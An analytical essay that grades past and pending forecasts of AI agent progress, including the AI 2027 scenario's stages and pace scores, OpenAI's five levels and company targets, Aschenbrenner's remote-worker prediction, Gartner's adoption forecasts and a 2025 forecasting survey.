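Some forecasts come partly true. The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year. It counts a prediction as a partial hit if the direction was right but a specific condition, such as the size of an event, was not met. It gives partial hits half credit and also publishes a stricter score that gives them none. Because the report grades its own predictions, it explains every grade so that readers can dispute it.

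A forecast should get credit only for claims that could have turned out false. An online tracker gave "100% accuracy" to the early predictions of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about the next few years of AI. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) objected that the tracker counted obvious claims, such as that the better agents are expensive, and claims that were already true when the scenario came out.

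### The forecasts and their results

Forecasts of agents are older than language models. In *Moving to Agentic AI*, Rasmus recalls one he published in the magazine Datamation in April 1995. He predicted that software agents would soon help with email, manage workflows and book restaurants, and that by 2000 they would begin to understand context and coordinate supply chains and payments between companies. He admits that this did not happen. Companies instead got robotic process automation, which follows predefined rules and so resembles a pipeline more than an agent.

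The table grades this forecast and the main recent ones as of 5 December 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmus | April 1995 | Software agents understand context and coordinate work between companies | 2000 | Miss |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI can work like a remote employee | 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI's five levels | July 2024 | AI advances from chatbots to whole organisations | None | Cannot be scored |
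| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | The first agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partial |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Coding agents are useful but unreliable, and personal assistants struggle to find users | Mid-2025 | Hit |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The best model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Miss (74.5%) |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | A superhuman coder exists | March 2027 | Open |
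| Anthropic's security chief | April 2025 | Virtual employees start work on company networks | April 2026 | Partial |
| Gartner | June 2025 | Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 | Open |
| Gartner | August 2025 | 40% of business applications include task-specific agents | End of 2026 | Open |
| Citrix | 2025 | AI use at work reaches the sixth of seven phases | 2027 or later | Early for the author, open for other workers |
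| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated research intern exists | September 2026 | Partial |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher exists | March 2028 | Open |
| Dutta and Stryker | Undated | Agents handle most of people's interaction with business software | 2027–2028 | Open |

Only six of the 14 forecasts have come due, which is too few for a useful success rate. Several grades also depend on how strictly one reads a vague claim.

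### The stages of AI 2027

The most detailed of these forecasts is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as it develops increasingly capable agents. The scenario draws on trends in computing power and benchmark scores, and on about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played out the events.

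| Date in the scenario | Agents in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Personal assistants order food and add up expenses but attract few users. Coding agents can save hours or days. | Mostly right |
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 is "great at helping with AI research" | Right about programming, less so about other research |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 makes algorithms improve 50% faster and resembles a "scatterbrained employee" who needs careful management | Right about programming, but the size of the speed-up is disputed |
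| Late 2026 | A version that costs a tenth as much comes out, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil | Not yet graded by the authors |
| January 2027 | Agent-2's parameters change every day, and it is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | Not yet due |

AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In its scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because experiments still take time and computing power. OpenBrain also keeps its human engineers, partly because "research taste", the ability to choose what to study, has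 proved hard to train. Even in this very fast scenario, agents take over programming before they take over choosing what to work on.

The forecast for January 2027 is that agents' memory will move into their parameters through daily updates. That looks unlikely by then because commercial agents still usually run on fixed parameters, though a company could be testing daily updates privately.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave 2027 as their mode, or single most likely year, and never said they were confident in it. Their medians were later. A mode and a median can differ by years. If a forecaster gives a milestone an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years, the mode is 2027, but the median is 2029 because the total first passes 50% that year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the co-author Scott Alexander suggests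 treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, which would mean about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

Several newspapers missed this distinction when the group published a new model around the start of 2026. They compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the medians in the new one, and so exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds. The AI Futures Project admits in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the authors had not reported their old medians prominently.

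### How the 65% grade was calculated

The authors graded their 2025 predictions in February 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, and the measurable ones were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. This does not mean that 65% of the predictions were right. A pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In its simplest form,

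pace = time the scenario allowed for a change / time the change took

OpenAI's valuation, for example, rose from $300 billion when the scenario was published in early April 2025 to $500 billion that October. In the scenario, the leading companies reached $500 billion in June. Assuming that means mid-June, the predicted rise took about 2.4 months. The actual rise took six, so the actual pace was about 0.4 times the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

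The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged, so a sceptic and an enthusiast could each cite the same data in support of their view. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which matters less to the authors than what AI can do with it. They therefore averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

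One of the predictions has two scores because of an error in a graph. The authors meant to publish their model's curve for METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, but the curve they published did not come from the model. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve and 1.04 times as fast as a corrected one. The first score is fair for the forecast readers saw in April 2025, but the second is more useful for judging the model behind it.

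The blog Second Thoughts criticised the overall figure for relying mainly on benchmark scores and data centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimate that the speed-up of AI research, which drives the rest of the scenario, was only 17% of what they had predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because they now believe AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they first thought. Suppose a forecast starts with a speed-up of 1.2 and predicts 1.4 a year later. If the true figures turn out to be 1.0 and 1.2, AI has improved by as much as predicted but has only reached the forecast's starting value. The low score still partly reflects a real error, because the forecast was wrong about the level.

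Outside graders also disagreed about the early predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that events were about a month behind the scenario and that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. That assessment was generous, because the scenario predicted a rise on SWE-bench Verified from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was only about 81% at the end of the year. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* focused on the two numerical predictions for mid-2025 and judged agents to be behind.

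By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace from 65% to between 70% and 90%. It had also removed some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. This makes sense for measuring recent progress, but it leaves out a clear miss, so the higher estimate does not by itself show that actual progress was catching up with the forecasts.

### Why the authors don't simply stretch the calendar

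The scenario came out in April 2025 and has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, the wait becomes

23 / 0.65 ≈ 35 months

which moves the milestone to March 2028. The same calculation moves the whole period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The authors did this calculation but did not adopt the result as their forecast. They expected growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow, so the pace of the past year might not last. They set up their model to reproduce the stretched dates without a slowdown, then added the slowdown, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model also tries to account for the automation of AI research, which could make the dates earlier.

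Stretching the scenario's dates produces a slower version of a fast case, not a new median, because the scenario describes a faster future than its authors' median forecasts. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was already 2030 when the scenario came out. A single average pace also can't capture a process in which progress in programming speeds up everything that follows.

Still, the authors use the method as a rough check. In August, Kokotajlo noted that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would lead to an "automated coder" in mid-2027, and progress at 60% would lead to one in early 2028. An automated coder, a somewhat weaker milestone than a superhuman coder, is AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Both dates fit the simple formula if the scenario reaches this milestone around December 2026. Kokotajlo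 moved his own forecast by one month in response.

### A forecast that moved in both directions

The authors' expectations moved later during 2025, then much earlier during 2026.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | The same | December 2030 | January 2035 |
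| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change between January and April. New models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizon, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also reduced the length of the tasks he assumed an automated coder would need to manage at 80% reliability, from three years to one. This second change is a personal judgement about how impressive the model seemed, while the first rests on measurements.

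Partly because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, the group added another method in August. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

months remaining = D · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

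The milestone's date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. In a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, the average estimate was 4. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought that was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With u = 1.04, the milestone moves to about April 2030. With Kokotajlo's original value of 2 but a doubling time of 3.6 months, it moves to November 2027.

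Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made the authors a little more confident. But they chose the inputs to all three methods themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It is harder to reach than an automated coder, and in August even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

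Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. One way to combine the two figures is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, which matches the speed-up they attribute to AI. On this measure, they estimated that actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

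The result depends heavily on that estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and the same calculation would then give an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4 times. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods. Most gave dates in the second half of 2027, while one based on what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028.

METR's time horizon suggests that AI progress is behind the scenario. At the scenario's pace, the 80% horizon for coding should reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about one working week. If its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or ten hours, it falls short by a factor of 12. Closing that gap would take about 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the recent rate. The comparison is rough, since METR has changed its tasks and companies may have stronger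 unreleased models. But another measure puts AI progress five months ahead of the scenario, while this one puts it about a year behind, so "on track" for 2027 is too simple a description.

### What the AI companies predicted

OpenAI's best-known stages have no dates. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff five levels of AI:

1. Chatbots, which hold conversations
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as a highly educated person
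3. Agents, which can spend days acting for a user
4. Innovators, which help to invent things
5. Organisations, which can do the work of an entire organisation

OpenAI said it was at the first level and close to the second. The release of o1 two months later fits that remark, although OpenAI presumably already knew about o1 when it made the remark.

The order of the levels could still be wrong, but it is also hard to test. Codex's contribution to the training of GPT-6.2 Astra seems to fit the fourth level, yet OpenAI's agents still cannot finish most half-day tasks without help, so the third level is far from complete. The levels seem to overlap, and the definitions do not specify how reliable an AI must be to reach one.

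In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change the output of companies. Because he wrote "might", the forecast can never be strictly false. As a forecast about programming, it did fairly well. By September 2025, Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $500 million, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. But in METR's trial of AI coding tools from early 2025, experienced developers took longer when they could use them. Outside the largest technology companies, revenue per worker has stayed flat. The forecast seems partly right, since agents did start doing paid work but most companies' output did not visibly change.

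Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, made a similar forecast in April 2025. He told Axios that he expected AI "virtual employees" with their own memories, roles and company accounts to begin working on company networks within a year, and he was concerned about how to secure them. Claude Tag, the Slack agent that Anthropic's Claude Code team uses, is close to what he described, but this example comes from one team at the company that makes the agent. It is also much easier to give an agent an account and some notes than to give it a role.

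Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning systems that surpass Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research credits the company for making a prediction but wishes it were more precise and included intermediate milestones. Redwood put the chance of the forecast coming true at about 6%. That estimate predates the strongest models of late 2026, and the deadline has not yet passed.

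In October 2025, OpenAI set targets of an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These are goals as well as forecasts, and OpenAI can direct money and staff towards them, so they should be more likely to come true than an outsider's predictions. This report counts the intern target as a partial hit because OpenAI's agents still needed frequent help on longer tasks. Altman said the company might miss the 2028 target. Outsiders could check that target more easily if OpenAI set a required success rate in advance.

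### The drop-in remote worker

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, expected AI to resemble a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027. A company would take it on like a new employee, and it would read the company's documents, message colleagues, use ordinary software and work independently on projects lasting weeks. This forecast is closer to role-level autonomy than most of the others.

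He also thought that fitting weaker models into a business, which takes a lot of engineering, might take longer than improving the models themselves. Companies might then still be setting up the older systems when the drop-in worker arrived, and the economic effect would seem sudden. The prediction of a sudden effect remains untested, but the prediction of slow adoption fits the evidence from 2026, when many companies had bought access to AI without working out how to use it.

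A scorecard from mid-2026, two years after Aschenbrenner made his eight main predictions, rated three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as wrong. The three on track concerned investment, growth in computing and algorithms, and performance on tests of knowledge work. His prediction that open models would fade was wrong, because the best ones were only about three to six months behind. The forecast that AI would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 was open, because agents were good at programming but none had demonstrated research from start to finish without supervision.

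The predictions that are on track therefore don't show that the prediction of a remote worker is too. A trillion-dollar investment programme and high scores on office tasks may be necessary for such a worker, but neither shows that a company can give it a job and leave it to work alone for weeks.

### Analysts and practitioners

In August 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast five stages. It predicted that every business application would have an AI assistant by the end of 2025, and that 40% would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Agents with different skills would work together within one application in 2027 and across applications in 2028. By 2029, at least half of knowledge workers would learn to create or manage agents.

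The 40% forecast is for the end of this month, but it will be difficult to grade because that requires a list of business applications and a way to distinguish agents from assistants. Gartner itself complained of "agentwashing", in which companies call their assistants agents. The forecast may already be too low if those assistants count, but it could be much too high if the model in an agent must choose its own steps.

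Two months earlier, Gartner had predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk control. The two forecasts are compatible, since one is about applications and the other is about projects. A software company could add an agent to a product used by thousands of firms while many of those firms abandoned their own agents. Cancellations will also be hard to count, because companies seldom announce them and a team that replaces a failed agent may describe the replacement as the same project.

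Dutta and Stryker predict that AI mostly assists people until 2026, that agents do most of the clicking and typing in 2027 and 2028 while people make the critical decisions, and that from 2029 users mainly set goals and limits. Each period includes several developments that need not arrive together. For 2027 and 2028, for example, they predict both that agents will communicate in a shared language and that hand-built connections between programs will become obsolete. MCP was already spreading in 2025, while many companies still wrote their own code to connect agents to internal systems.

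In 2025, Madden of Citrix placed the sixth phase of his roadmap in 2027 or later. He now says it accurately describes how he has worked since January 2026, and that events moved about three times as fast as he expected. But this is one enthusiast's account of his own work. He estimates that most workers still use AI as a faster search engine and that perhaps 20% use it for back-and-forth thinking.

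His new roadmap seems to put his current way of working at the third of seven stages, where the AI has access to all his documents and notes. His old roadmap put the same way of working near the end, so someone who read only the new one might think he had barely started. He expects the stage at which agents work overnight and queue up questions for people to be "real" by the end of 2027, but does not say for how many workers.

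### How often such forecasts come true

A forecast's grade is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the prediction was. The State of AI Report offers a useful comparison because it has graded 69 year-ahead predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Full hits make up 48%, and half credit for partial hits raises the score to 57%. The ten predictions made in 2025 scored only 45% on the same basis, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

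Many of these predictions were for specific and unusual events, so a success rate of about half is better than it sounds. Someone who predicted every year that a given company would not collapse would score higher but give readers little information. The predictions made up to 2024 did best on what AI companies would build and sell (75% with half credit) and much worse on investment and geopolitics (38% each), although some topics had only a few predictions.

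The authors say their misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. They graded it a miss, but it came true later. Most stage forecasts look more than a year ahead, so their dates probably deserve less confidence than the dates in these one-year predictions.

The 2025 AI Digest survey asked a larger group of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, to forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, published an analysis of the results. The last column here divides the actual increase by the increase the median respondent expected.

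| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual increase / expected increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
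| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 where it had set a new record, although some respondents answered before seeing those scores. The starting revenue figure was out of date, which explains part of the error in the revenue forecast. The true figure was about $6.4 billion, and tripling it, at the high end of the growth many respondents expected, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

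People who expected human-level AI before 2030 did about as well at forecasting benchmark scores one year ahead as those who expected it later. Accuracy on these forecasts is therefore weak evidence that someone's longer-term forecast is right. People who expect the same scores next year can still disagree completely about how well those scores predict whether AI can do a job.

### Where the errors tend to fall

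Forecasts of capability have erred in both directions. The survey's forecasts were close for mathematics and machine learning, too low for computer use and cybersecurity, and too high for software repairs. *AI 2027* also overestimated scores on software repairs, perhaps because they rise more slowly when the remaining problems are harder or faulty. The AI Futures Project first moved its forecast dates years later and then years earlier, so correcting every capability forecast in the same direction would not have helped.

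AI adoption has come later than people expected by some measures, but not all. Spending on AI grew more than twice as much as the survey predicted, even though the respondents were unusually optimistic about AI. Changes in how whole companies work have been slower. Spending can grow faster than companies change because a few heavy users can spend a great deal. A forecast of adoption should therefore state whether it refers to money spent, people using a product or jobs that have changed.

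Vague stages are the most common problem, and the hardest to correct afterwards. OpenAI's levels have no dates, Altman says only that agents "may" join the workforce, and Sang and colleagues do not define role-level autonomy. A sympathetic grader can count a stage as reached at its earliest example, while a critic can wait until everyone has reached it. For the remote worker stage, their dates could easily be a decade apart.

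Rasmus, whose own forecast of stages failed in 2000, now argues that agents develop more like the branches of a tree than in orderly stages. Agents in use today partly support his view, because programmers let a model run for hours while an insurance company using a similar model may still fix every step in advance. A stage forecast that specified the kind of work would at least allow programming and insurance to reach a stage at different times.
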